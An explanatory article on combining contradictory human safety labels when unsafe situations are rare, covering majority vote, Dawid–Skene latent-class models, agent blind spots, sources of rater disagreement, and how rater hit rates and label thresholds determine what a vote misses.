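# Aggregating contradictory human safety labels when unsafe situations are rare

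## Contradictory safety labels and what has to be estimated

Label aggregation is the statistical problem of combining several judgements of the same thing into one. In AI safety, people usually judge something an AI system did, such as a self-driving car's manoeuvre or a chatbot's reply. Developers show each of these situations to several raters, who each label it "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Raters often contradict each other, but training or testing a system on their labels usually requires a single label per situation.

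Developers typically resolve contradictory labels by majority vote, which gives each situation the label it received most often (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*). Majority vote has good theoretical support when safe and unsafe situations are about equally common. But unsafe situations are usually rare, and then a vote can be right nearly all the time and still miss the unsafe situations, which matter most. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in industrial inspection. The main alternative is a latent-class model, a statistical model in which an unobserved class (safe or unsafe) determines how likely each label is. The best known is the Dawid–Skene model (1979).

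### A car that cannot recognise an ambulance

*Identifying artificial intelligence “blind spots”* (MIT News) describes an autonomous car that is trained in simulation and whose sensors cannot distinguish an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car. On real roads, it meets a large white vehicle ten times and drives on each time. Nine of these vehicles are cars, so driving on is labeled "acceptable". The other is an ambulance with its siren on, so driving on is labeled "unacceptable" because the autonomous car should have slowed and pulled over. Since the sensors cannot tell these cases apart, all ten labels are recorded for the same situation, and a majority vote labels it "safe".

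The labels in this example conflict because the car perceives two different real cases as the same situation, even though nobody made a mistake. Labels for chatbot replies more often conflict because raters misread their instructions or disagree about what counts as harm. The example is based on *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which defines a blind spot as a situation, as the agent perceives it, where the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real cases that look the same to it.

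The words "at least one" mean that a single ambulance makes the white vehicle unsafe, however many uneventful encounters surround it. If the engineers had asked only whether driving on is right on most occasions, the vote would have been correct. A situation therefore has a true label, meaning its unobserved status as safe or unsafe, only relative to a definition that someone has fixed in advance. Without that definition, there is no way to tell whether any aggregation method got the answer right.

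### The rates behind the labels

Suppose a person drives while the car's software compares each of the driver's actions with what it would have done. It records "acceptable" for a match and "unacceptable" for a mismatch. This is an easy way to collect labels, but it produces some false alarms. If the driver overtakes a slow lorry when the software would have waited behind it, the software records "unacceptable" even if waiting would also have been fine. The numbers below are invented, and in practice nobody would know the values in the last column, but ten situations with ten labels each might look like this.

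| Situation as the car perceives it | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" | Majority vote | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large white vehicle alongside | 9 | 1 | safe | unsafe |
| Dark, shiny road surface | 6 | 4 | safe | unsafe |
| Slow lorry ahead | 9 | 1 | safe | safe |
| Roundabout, light traffic | 9 | 1 | safe | safe |
| Empty lane, dry road | 10 | 0 | safe | safe |
| Parked cars on one side | 10 | 0 | safe | safe |
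| Motorway exit | 10 | 0 | safe | safe |
| Green light, clear junction | 10 | 0 | safe | safe |
| Cyclist ahead, wide lane | 10 | 0 | safe | safe |
| Car merging from a slip road | 10 | 0 | safe | safe |

The prevalence is the share of situations that are truly unsafe, here two in ten, or 0.2. That is high for a safety problem, but it keeps the table short.

The hit rate is the probability that one judgement of an unsafe situation is "unacceptable". The two unsafe situations received 20 labels, five of them "unacceptable", so the hit rate is 0.25. This average hides a difference between the two situations. The white vehicle was labelled "unacceptable" one time in ten, and the shiny road, which is sometimes wet and sometimes icy, four times in ten. The false-alarm rate is the probability that one judgement of a safe situation is "unacceptable". Two of the 80 labels on safe situations were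 "unacceptable", so the false-alarm rate is 0.025.

A confusion matrix collects these rates. Each row gives the probability of each assigned label for one true label, so the row adds up to 1.

| True label | "Acceptable" | "Unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| unsafe | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A single accuracy figure can be misleading when unsafe situations are rare. In this data, 83 of the 100 labels agree with the true label, but a rater who wrote "acceptable" every time would have scored 80. The two rows of the matrix can also differ a lot from one rater to the next. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted the Dawid–Skene model to the judgements of five dentists looking for decay in X-rays. Four of them were highly accurate on healthy teeth and weaker on decayed ones, while the fifth was much better at spotting decay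 than at recognising a healthy tooth. When most teeth are healthy, any overall score will rank the first four above the fifth, even if finding decay is all that matters.

The same problem applies to the aggregated result, which is why recall matters. Recall is the share of truly unsafe situations that the aggregated result flags. The vote in the table is right about eight out of ten situations, but its recall is zero. Flagging every situation with at least one "unacceptable" label would raise recall to 1, but it would also wrongly flag the lorry and the roundabout.

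### What one label is worth

The posterior probability is the probability that a situation is unsafe, given its labels and the fitted model. Bayes' rule supplies it, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. These are the prior odds, the odds before any label comes in. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) give the rule in one line:

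posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A label's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it appears in unsafe situations divided by the rate at which it appears in safe ones. For an "unacceptable" label, this is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.25/0.025 = 10. One such label raises the odds that a situation is unsafe from 1:4 to 10:4, or the probability from 0.2 to 0.71. For an "acceptable" label, the ratio is 0.75/0.975, about 0.77, which lowers the probability only from 0.2 to 0.16. An "unacceptable" label is therefore much stronger evidence than an "acceptable" one, but a majority vote gives them equal weight.

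Even after a strong label, a situation can have a small probability of being unsafe if the prior odds are small enough. An example in the slides is Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease that affects one person in 15,000. Certain eye problems occur in 70 per cent of people with the disease and 7 per cent of people without it, so the likelihood ratio is again 10. A patient with the eye problems still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the disease. Similarly, if one road situation in a hundred were unsafe instead of one in five, a single "unacceptable" label would raise the probability that a situation is unsafe to about 9 per cent.

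At the other extreme, if the false-alarm rate is exactly zero, one "unacceptable" label proves a situation unsafe, however rare unsafe situations are. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use this when a supervisor judges the agent's own actions directly. They define such a supervisor as never giving a safe situation an "unacceptable" label, so they fix the safe row of the confusion matrix at 1 and 0. If the labels for the white vehicle came from a supervisor like that, no model would be needed to classify it. Situations with only "acceptable" labels would still be uncertain, because an ambulance may not have come past yet. All this assumes that the supervisor never intervenes without cause, which was true of the simulated supervisors in their experiments but is a strong assumption to make about a person.

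When a situation has several labels, their ratios can be multiplied together if the labels are independent given the true label. For the white vehicle, one factor of 10 and nine factors of 0.77 multiply to about 0.94, so the single "unacceptable" label almost cancels the nine "acceptable" ones. The probability that the situation is unsafe ends at 0.19, close to where it began. Ten "acceptable" labels would have lowered it to 0.02.

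When raters differ in skill, their labels shift the odds by different amounts. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case with three raters and two categories, the rarer of which has a prevalence of 0.2. Two raters choose the rare category, and their labels multiply its odds by about 1.9 and 2.2. The third rater, who is the most accurate, chooses the common category, and that label divides the odds by 8. The rare category wins the vote but ends with a probability of 0.11. A model of this kind can overrule a vote in either direction, so it does not necessarily raise more alarms.

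### A label and a confidence

The arithmetic above relied on the column of true labels. Without it, the problem is circular, because the error rates and the true labels are each needed to calculate the other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with medical records, where clinicians make errors and the patient's true answer is unavailable. They showed how to estimate the error rates and the true answers together from the recorded answers alone. Their data included five anaesthetists' ratings of 45 patients' health before surgery. In 2018 Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to agents' blind spots.

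They take two outputs from the model for every situation, an estimated true label and a confidence in that label. If the estimate is simply the more probable of the two labels, the confidence is its posterior probability. With the rates in the table, the model labels the white vehicle "safe" with a confidence of 0.81 and the empty lane "safe" with a confidence of 0.98. The first label is wrong, as the vote was. MIT News reports that the algorithm can learn to mark a situation as a blind spot even though the agent acted acceptably 90 per cent of the time. This is possible, but it depends on the error rates and on how probable "unsafe" must be before a situation is flagged. The vote also labelled both situations "safe", but the model's confidence adds that the white vehicle is about ten times as likely as the empty lane to be unsafe.

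The anaesthetists' ratings are a real example of this. When Pullin and colleagues refitted them, 40 of the 45 patients each fell into a single health category with almost no uncertainty. For one of the others, the probabilities were 0.60 for the second category and 0.40 for the first. Recording only "category 2" for that patient would discard most of the information in the anaesthetists' disagreement. Passonneau and Carpenter argue for attaching a measure of certainty to every label for much the same reason.

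Confidence is most useful when it helps the agent decide whether to ask a person for help. Asking every time is safe but wears the person out, and an agent that never asks will repeat its mistakes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train a classifier on the aggregated labels, weighted by confidence, to estimate the probability that each situation is a blind spot, including situations nobody has labeled. When the probability exceeds a cutoff, the agent stops and asks what to do.

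The experiment used a version of the video game FlappyBird, in which a bird must fly between pipes. The agent loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes, but it cannot tell copper from steel. With a simulated supervisor who objected only to seriously bad actions, an agent that never asked for help scored about −316 and one that always asked scored about 13. An agent that asked only when the classifier predicted a blind spot asked 14 per cent of the time and scored about −125, using the best of the three kinds of feedback compared. That score is a little over halfway from never asking to always asking, but the agent still lost far more points than it won.

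## Find out why the labels for one situation disagree

Nine "acceptable" labels and one "unacceptable" label may mean that one vehicle in ten was an ambulance, that one rater clicked the wrong button, or that one rater in ten objects to something the others tolerate. All three explanations produce the same counts, so engineers have to look at how the labels came about to tell which is right. What they find determines which definition of the true label makes sense.

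### Cases that look alike to the system

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, call the ambulance problem "state-representation noise". The labeler sees the siren, but the car's state representation has no feature for it.

Under the "at least one" definition, one correct "unacceptable" label establishes that a situation is unsafe, and such a label can still appear after any number of "acceptable" ones. Suppose one matching vehicle in ten is an ambulance and the encounters are independent. The chance that none of the first ten vehicles is an ambulance is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 0.35. The car would need 29 encounters to bring the chance of meeting no ambulance below 5 per cent, and 299 if only one vehicle in a hundred were an ambulance.

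Someone has to check the original recordings to recognise this cause. If a feature that the system does not register, such as a siren, separates the "acceptable" cases from the "unacceptable" ones, the labels conflict because the system's view is incomplete. Ten more encounters might provide new information about ambulances, whereas asking ten more people to judge the same recordings would not.

### Labels inferred from what somebody did

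Some labels contradict each other because nobody judged the agent's action. For example, the software recorded a false alarm because the driver overtook the slow lorry. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this action-mismatch noise, and it affects any label that software infers from behaviour. A user may rewrite a chatbot's draft before sending it even if they found the draft acceptable.

Mismatches make the "unacceptable" labels unreliable by raising the false-alarm rate in the confusion matrix. Hidden differences between cases lower the hit rate, so a team can conclude less from the "acceptable" labels. A team whose labels come from demonstrations has both problems and can no longer treat a single "unacceptable" label as proof.

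Asking the demonstrator about the agent's own action can resolve a doubtful label. In one of the feedback schemes that Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare, the person first demonstrates the task and then reviews every mismatch, marking the agent's action "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The review does not remove the hidden differences, since the agent still cannot see the siren. Having a person watch and correct the agent avoids mismatches but takes constant monitoring. The choice of feedback also affects which situations receive labels.

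### Slips and second thoughts

People also contradict themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts covered four tasks, including spotting offensive language, and the researchers chose texts on which earlier raters had disagreed. On average, the workers contradicted themselves 26 per cent of the time and one another 33 per cent of the time. Both rates would presumably be lower on easier texts, but disputed texts are the ones that matter here.

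A person may label the same text differently the second time because the text is ambiguous, not because they made a mistake. Abercrombie and colleagues expected people to keep their labels when a text was a matter of opinion and to change them when it was ambiguous. To test this, two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The categories did not explain the pattern of agreement, and the two researchers often disagreed about which category a text belonged in. A changed label is therefore a reason to look at the text again, but it does not show why the person changed it.

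Asking raters for reasons gives more evidence about why their labels disagree. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They failed to uphold about 11 per cent of their own.

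Removing those labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted raised it to 0.69, though part of that rise is automatic because this step deletes labels the others reject. Even then, the sentence pairs had 1.28 different labels on average. Some of the disagreement was error, but some remained after every check. The procedure took each rater about 41 hours for 500 items.

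### Raters who apply different rules

Relabelling cannot expose a rater who misreads the instructions in the same way every time. Oesterling and colleagues looked for such raters in DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people all labelled for safety. For each person, they fitted a small model that predicts the person's labels from features of the conversation, such as a false claim by the user or a change of subject by the chatbot. The model is a list of readable rules, each marking a conversation as unsafe when certain features occur together. They fitted a similar model to labels from safety experts, then looked for rules that a rater followed and the experts did not.

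Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Because the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply, Oesterling and colleagues class this as an operational failure, which calls for clearer instructions, training and quality control. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either case, so the researchers class these disagreements as policy ambiguity, which calls for a better policy.

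The method needs no extra work from the raters, but the rules it produces still need to be checked. In a controlled test, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method found this difference. On labels from five AI models, though, the rules and a related scoring model were right only 71 to 83 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the method can show which raters disagree and about what, but not why.

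An experiment can test whether labels disagree because the rule is unclear. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and every group judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. Kappa in the table is agreement corrected for chance.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
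|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal feelings. A team that defines "harmful" for its raters in one sentence is therefore probably collecting opinions, even if it doesn't intend to. The detailed guidelines made raters consistent, but that does not show that the guidelines define "harmful" correctly.

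### Raters who hold different values

Even experts who have trained together on a written rubric can disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented mental-health messages, using a rubric with eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric together. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

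The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

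Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. A rule stating whether the reminder is compulsory would probably still bring the ratings together, but by settling which psychiatrist's view applies, without changing either one's mind. Oesterling and colleagues similarly say that the boundary between ambiguity and value differences is often blurry, because clarifying a policy often means making a moral choice.

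Three raters are too few to show how common a view is. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a much larger dataset built to study differences between groups. Its 637 raters came from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They judged 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a text prompt and the image an AI system made from it. They rated on five-point scales how harmful the image was to them and how harmful others would find it. The analysis used the 31,980 responses that remained after attention checks with harmless images and a manual review to remove careless raters.

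The researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had split, so the overall agreement of 0.24 is not typical of safety labels. Differences between broad groups were real but small. If one woman and one man rate how harmful an image is to them personally, the probability that the woman's rating is higher is 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability is 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and 0.503 for a rater in the youngest age band compared with one in the oldest.

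Small differences between groups of raters can still change whether a particular image is flagged. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. Among the 450 images chosen for possible bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that a panel of other raters would pass. Professional raters trained in safety policy also passed many of the bias-related images that the diverse pool considered harmful. The dataset does not record the professionals' backgrounds, so it is unclear whether their training or their experience explains the gap.

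Oesterling and colleagues found similar differences in chatbot conversations. In one, a user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot talked warmly about nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. For most of the demographic groups, there were rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A majority vote would remove those objections from the training data.

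### Choosing a definition of the true label

Each cause calls for its own definition of "unsafe", and the same pair of contradictory labels means something different under each.

| Why the labels conflict | A definition of "unsafe" that fits | What the contradiction means |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden differences between cases | The action is unacceptable in at least one matching real case | Both labels can be correct, and the situation is unsafe |
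| Labels inferred from behaviour | A person who considers the agent's own action finds it unacceptable | The "unacceptable" label may be a false alarm |
| Slips | Raters call it unacceptable after a careful second look | At least one rater would withdraw a label |
| Unclear rules | It breaks the written rule | One label is an error, once the rule covers the case |
| Different values | More than a stated share of a stated group objects | Both labels can be accurate reports of opinion |

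A project may need two of these definitions together. The car's engineers, for example, need "breaks the written rule" to decide what is unacceptable in a single case, and "at least one matching case" to get from single cases to a judgment about the situation. But a project cannot collect labels under one definition and interpret them under another. If raters said whether they personally felt a post was hateful, a dissenting label is not evidence that anyone misapplied the company's policy.

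### Whether dissent should count as error

Many researchers object to treating disagreement over values as error. Barbara Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about AI harm, describes perspectivism, the school of thought that researchers should preserve disagreement and model it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports this with a case study in which much of the disagreement came from stable habits of individual raters and from pairs of raters who consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

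The objection matters for the Dawid–Skene model, which assumes one true label per situation. Suppose a rater labels 80 per cent of dangerous replies "unacceptable" and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Each "unacceptable" label from this rater multiplies the odds of danger by 16. Suppose the rater also objects on principle to replies that change the subject, which most raters accept. If the model classes those replies as safe and the rater's false-alarm rate rises to 20 per cent, the multiplier falls to 4. The model then gives less weight to all of this rater's warnings, including those about dangers on which raters' values don't differ.

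Aggregation also cannot reconcile incompatible views. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, studied ways of combining safety labels from demographically diverse raters. They found that existing methods failed to remove the contradictions and erased differences between intersectional groups.

These are good reasons not to call a minority view a mistake, but a developer still has to choose whose view to apply. A filter either blocks a reply or lets it through, so whoever sets it decides whose objections count. Röttger and colleagues give the example of social media companies, which moderate posts under their own content policies and need labels that apply them. They recommend that a dataset's creators decide at the start whether to record different beliefs or to encode one. If the creators don't decide, the dataset is of little use for either purpose.

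Clarifying the rule is the most direct way to decide between conflicting views. It puts the chosen view in writing, so raters can apply it and outsiders can challenge it. But the people who write the rule may never hear from those it affects. No rule covers every case, so some labels will still depend on personal judgement.

Modelling groups separately keeps a minority's objections visible. A developer could estimate the probability that each group's members consider a reply unsafe, and hold the reply back if any group's probability is high. Oesterling and colleagues suggest a similar method, which adds the rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority. The number of labels limits this approach. DIVE has about one response per image from each of its 30 groups, which is too few to estimate a group's view of a single image, though it has about six from each of the five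 ethnicities.

A rater's group is also only a rough guide to their views. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means that raters agree as much with outsiders as with their own group. Most values lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and the highest, for Black raters aged 18 to 27, was about 1.4. *Who and What?* (2026) similarly attributes much of the variation in labels to how individual raters respond to particular items, and less to the raters' characteristics or the items alone.

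The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of labels, recording that three raters in ten objected, instead of reducing them to a single verdict. But ten labels give only a rough estimate of a population's views. If three of ten randomly chosen people object, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of the population that would object runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture requires dozens or even hundreds of raters per item.

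The share of people who object is also easy to confuse with a posterior probability. A posterior of 0.3 is a 30% probability that the situation is unsafe, assuming it has one true status, whereas a share of 0.3 means that three people in ten object. More labels would usually move the posterior towards 0 or 1, but they would only make the estimate of the share more precise. Even if the share were known exactly, someone would still have to decide how large it must be to block the reply.

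### A procedure for sorting the contradictions

The checks run from the cheapest to the most expensive, so that raters spend their time only on contradictions that records cannot explain.

1. Write down the definition of "unsafe" before examining the labels, including whether one bad matching case is enough.
2. Take a sample of situations with contradictory labels and retrieve the original recording or conversation behind each label. If the labels follow a difference that the system cannot detect, keep them all and apply the "at least one" definition.
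3. If software inferred any label from behaviour, show a person the agent's own action and ask whether it was acceptable.
4. Have the same raters relabel the remaining items after two weeks or more, without seeing their earlier answers. Include the majority's labels as well as the dissenting ones. A review of the "unacceptable" labels alone could only remove alarms, never add any.
5. Ask for a one-sentence reason with each new label, and for the rule the rater applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters do not usually record this, so the link between rule and label is lost. It also warns that raters who report both may choose the label first and then find a rule to fit, so ask for the rule first.
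6. Show the raters all the reasons without names and let them withdraw any of their own labels. Correct the withdrawn labels as slips. If a reason concerns the wrong thing, such as the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply, fix the instructions and collect that rater's labels again.
7. If the reasons rest on different readings of the rule, rewrite the rule with examples and relabel the affected items. If the raters agree on what the rule means and still object to it, pass the case to whoever is responsible for the rule and record how the raters split.

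The reason a rater gives for a label is evidence, but it can be wrong. Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's rules from the labels instead, citing psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision. A stated reason deserves more trust when it fits the rater's other labels. If a rater claims to object to every change of subject but has passed a dozen of them, the stated reason is probably not the real one.

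## Work out what a majority vote will miss

Some situations will still have contradictory labels after a team has settled its definition of "unsafe" and corrected the slips. The team must then decide how many "unacceptable" labels it needs to call a situation unsafe. A majority vote requires more than half. Whether that threshold is too high depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of labels. With even rough guesses at these, a team can calculate what a majority vote will miss before relying on it.

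### A thousand situations with ten labels each

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 situations are unsafe and each situation has ten labels. The hit rate is 0.3, the false-alarm rate is 0.02, and the labels are independent given the true label. An unsafe situation gets three "unacceptable" labels on average, but a majority requires six.

The binomial formula gives the probability that an unsafe situation receives exactly k "unacceptable" labels:

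C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ

C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k labels out of ten. For six labels, the formula gives 210 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴, or 0.037. Adding the probabilities for seven through ten labels brings the total to 0.047, so a majority vote finds about 2.4 of the 50 unsafe situations. Replacing 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.02 and 0.98 in the same sum gives the chance of flagging a safe situation. For a majority vote, that chance is practically zero.

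The table repeats the calculation for lower bars.

| "Unacceptable" labels needed to flag a situation | Unsafe situations found (of 50) | Safe situations flagged (of 950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 6 or more (majority vote) | 2.4 | 0 | 95.2% |
| 5 or more (ties count as unsafe) | 7.5 | 0 | 95.8% |
| 4 or more | 17.5 | 0 | 96.7% |
| 3 or more | 31 | 1 | 98.0% |
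| 2 or more | 43 | 15 | 97.7% |
| 1 or more | 49 | 174 | 82.5% |

A majority vote is hard to defend here, because lowering the threshold from six labels to three finds 31 unsafe situations instead of 2.4 and adds one false alarm. Below three, the choice is less obvious. A threshold of two finds 12 more unsafe situations and adds slightly more than 12 false alarms, while a threshold of one finds another six and adds 158 false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

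Accuracy is again a poor guide, because the one-label rule finds nearly every unsafe situation yet is much less accurate than a rule that never flags anything.

### Low hit rates cause the misses and low prevalence hides them

A majority vote misses unsafe situations because raters usually fail to recognise them, however rare or common those situations are. In the example, the vote would still find under 5 per cent of unsafe situations if half of all situations were unsafe and the hit rate stayed at 0.3. With a hit rate of 0.7, it would find 85 per cent of them, even if they were as rare as they are in the example.

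Collecting more labels makes this worse. The table shows the share of unsafe situations that a majority vote finds, with only odd numbers of labels included to avoid ties.

| Labels per situation | Found if the hit rate is 0.3 | Found if the hit rate is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 21 | 3% | 97% |

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same pattern in real judgements. Students judged whether white blood cells in images were "blasts", meaning cancerous cells. When only one image in ten showed a blast, the students missed 51.1 per cent of the blasts on average. The researchers then took majority votes of one, three, five and seven randomly chosen judgements per image, and the miss rate rose with each increase in the number of judgements. When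 a quarter or half of the images showed blasts, the students missed a smaller share, and larger votes reduced the misses further.

Singer and colleagues' majority-vote scores for individual datasets also suggest that rarity alone is not the problem. A vote recovered 92 per cent of the rare class in Jigsaw, a set of online comments rated for toxicity, where the common class is six times as large. It recovered only 10 per cent in HITspam, a spam-detection dataset where the common class is about twice as large. Both datasets have about 20 or more labels per item. However, every other method in the comparison did equally badly on HITspam, so its labels may contain little usable information.

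Two other datasets in that comparison, CF and CF\*, have the same imbalance of about ten to one but different numbers of labels. The vote recovered a third of the rarest class in CF, which has about six labels per item, and a ninth in CF\*, which has about 20. The calculation also predicts that more labels lower recall when the hit rate is low. This is weak evidence, because both datasets have more than two classes, different people may have labelled them, and the recall figures could come from as few as nine rare items.

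Low prevalence makes the failure hard to see. With a hit rate of 0.3, the vote would be 52 per cent accurate if half of all situations were unsafe, which is low enough that somebody would notice. It is 95.2 per cent accurate when 5 per cent are unsafe and 99 per cent accurate when 1 per cent are, even though it finds the same small share of unsafe situations each time.

Low prevalence also affects any classifier that a team trains on the vote's results. In the example, the training data would contain two or three situations marked "unsafe", and another 47 or 48 unsafe ones marked "safe". A classifier that labelled everything "safe" would match 99.8 per cent of those labels. It would score just as well on other situations labelled by the same kind of vote.

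In a second experiment, on a commercial labelling platform, Epping and colleagues measured how far such errors carry over to image classifiers trained on crowd labels. A fifth of the images to be labelled showed blasts. The crowd labels, made from nine yes-or-no answers, missed 28 per cent of the blasts, and the classifiers missed 24 per cent of the blasts in new images. The researchers could measure this only because experts had supplied true labels for every image.

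### Condorcet's theorem, one class at a time

The usual mathematical argument for voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as voters are added. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) points out that, by the same theorem, the majority can do much worse than an individual if each voter is wrong slightly more often than right.

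Suppose three voters are each right with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The total is 0.784 when p = 0.7, which is better than one voter, and 0.216 when p = 0.3, which is worse.

Using the accuracy of all labels as p in the theorem overstates how well a majority vote will do. In the 1,000-situation example, raters are right about 98 per cent of the time on the 950 safe situations and 30 per cent of the time on the 50 unsafe ones, so 94.6 per cent of all labels are correct. With p = 0.946, the theorem implies that a vote of ten is almost infallible. But the theorem requires independent errors, and here raters tend to be wrong about the same 50 situations. As the team collects more labels per situation, the vote's accuracy will approach 95 per cent and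 its recall will approach zero.

A single p is adequate only if raters recognise safe and unsafe situations equally well. Li and Yu (2014) define models for both cases in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*. The "one-coin" model gives each rater one accuracy, while the "two-coin" model gives each rater a separate accuracy for each class, which here means a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

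Singer and colleagues restate Condorcet's theorem class by class. For each class, they divide the raters into specialists, whose accuracy on that class is clearly above one half, and everyone else, and they give each group a minimum accuracy. If the average of these minimums, weighted by group size, exceeds one half for every class, the vote's error rate falls to zero as the number of raters grows. Because each class must meet this condition separately, high accuracy on safe situations cannot make up for low accuracy on unsafe ones.

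For example, suppose specialists recognise at least 80 per cent of unsafe situations and everyone else recognises at least 10 per cent. The condition holds only if more than 57 per cent of raters are specialists. If the other raters might recognise none, the figure rises to 62.5 per cent. A few very good raters are therefore not enough for an unweighted vote, however large the panel.

When the condition holds, the share of situations that the vote marks "unsafe" also approaches the true prevalence as raters are added. When it fails, that share can be badly wrong, so a team that finds almost no unsafe situations by voting can't conclude that there are almost none. In the example, the vote would mark about one situation in 400 as unsafe, when the true figure is one in 20, and extra labels would lower the estimate further.

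Condorcet's jury theorem concerns very large panels, and small panels need a hit rate further above 0.5. If the hit rate were 0.55, which is enough to satisfy the theorem, a vote requiring six "unsafe" labels out of ten would still miss about half of the unsafe situations.

### Whether rarity lowers the hit rate itself

Prevalence and hit rate, treated separately so far, may be linked in practice, because people tend to miss things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50 to 1 per cent, and misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect, and drivers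 are less likely to notice hazards when hazards are rare.

The 30 per cent miss rate in Wolfe's experiment leaves a hit rate of 0.7, so a majority vote would still catch most targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40 per cent or more at a prevalence of 10 per cent or below, which is close to the 50 per cent at which a majority vote starts to fail. Epping and colleagues' students missed more than half. Rarity probably makes a majority vote fail mainly on tasks that were already difficult.

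The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguishes between two possible effects of rare targets. People might become worse at telling targets from other items, or they might demand more evidence before they report one. The meta-analysis found that people demanded much more evidence, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

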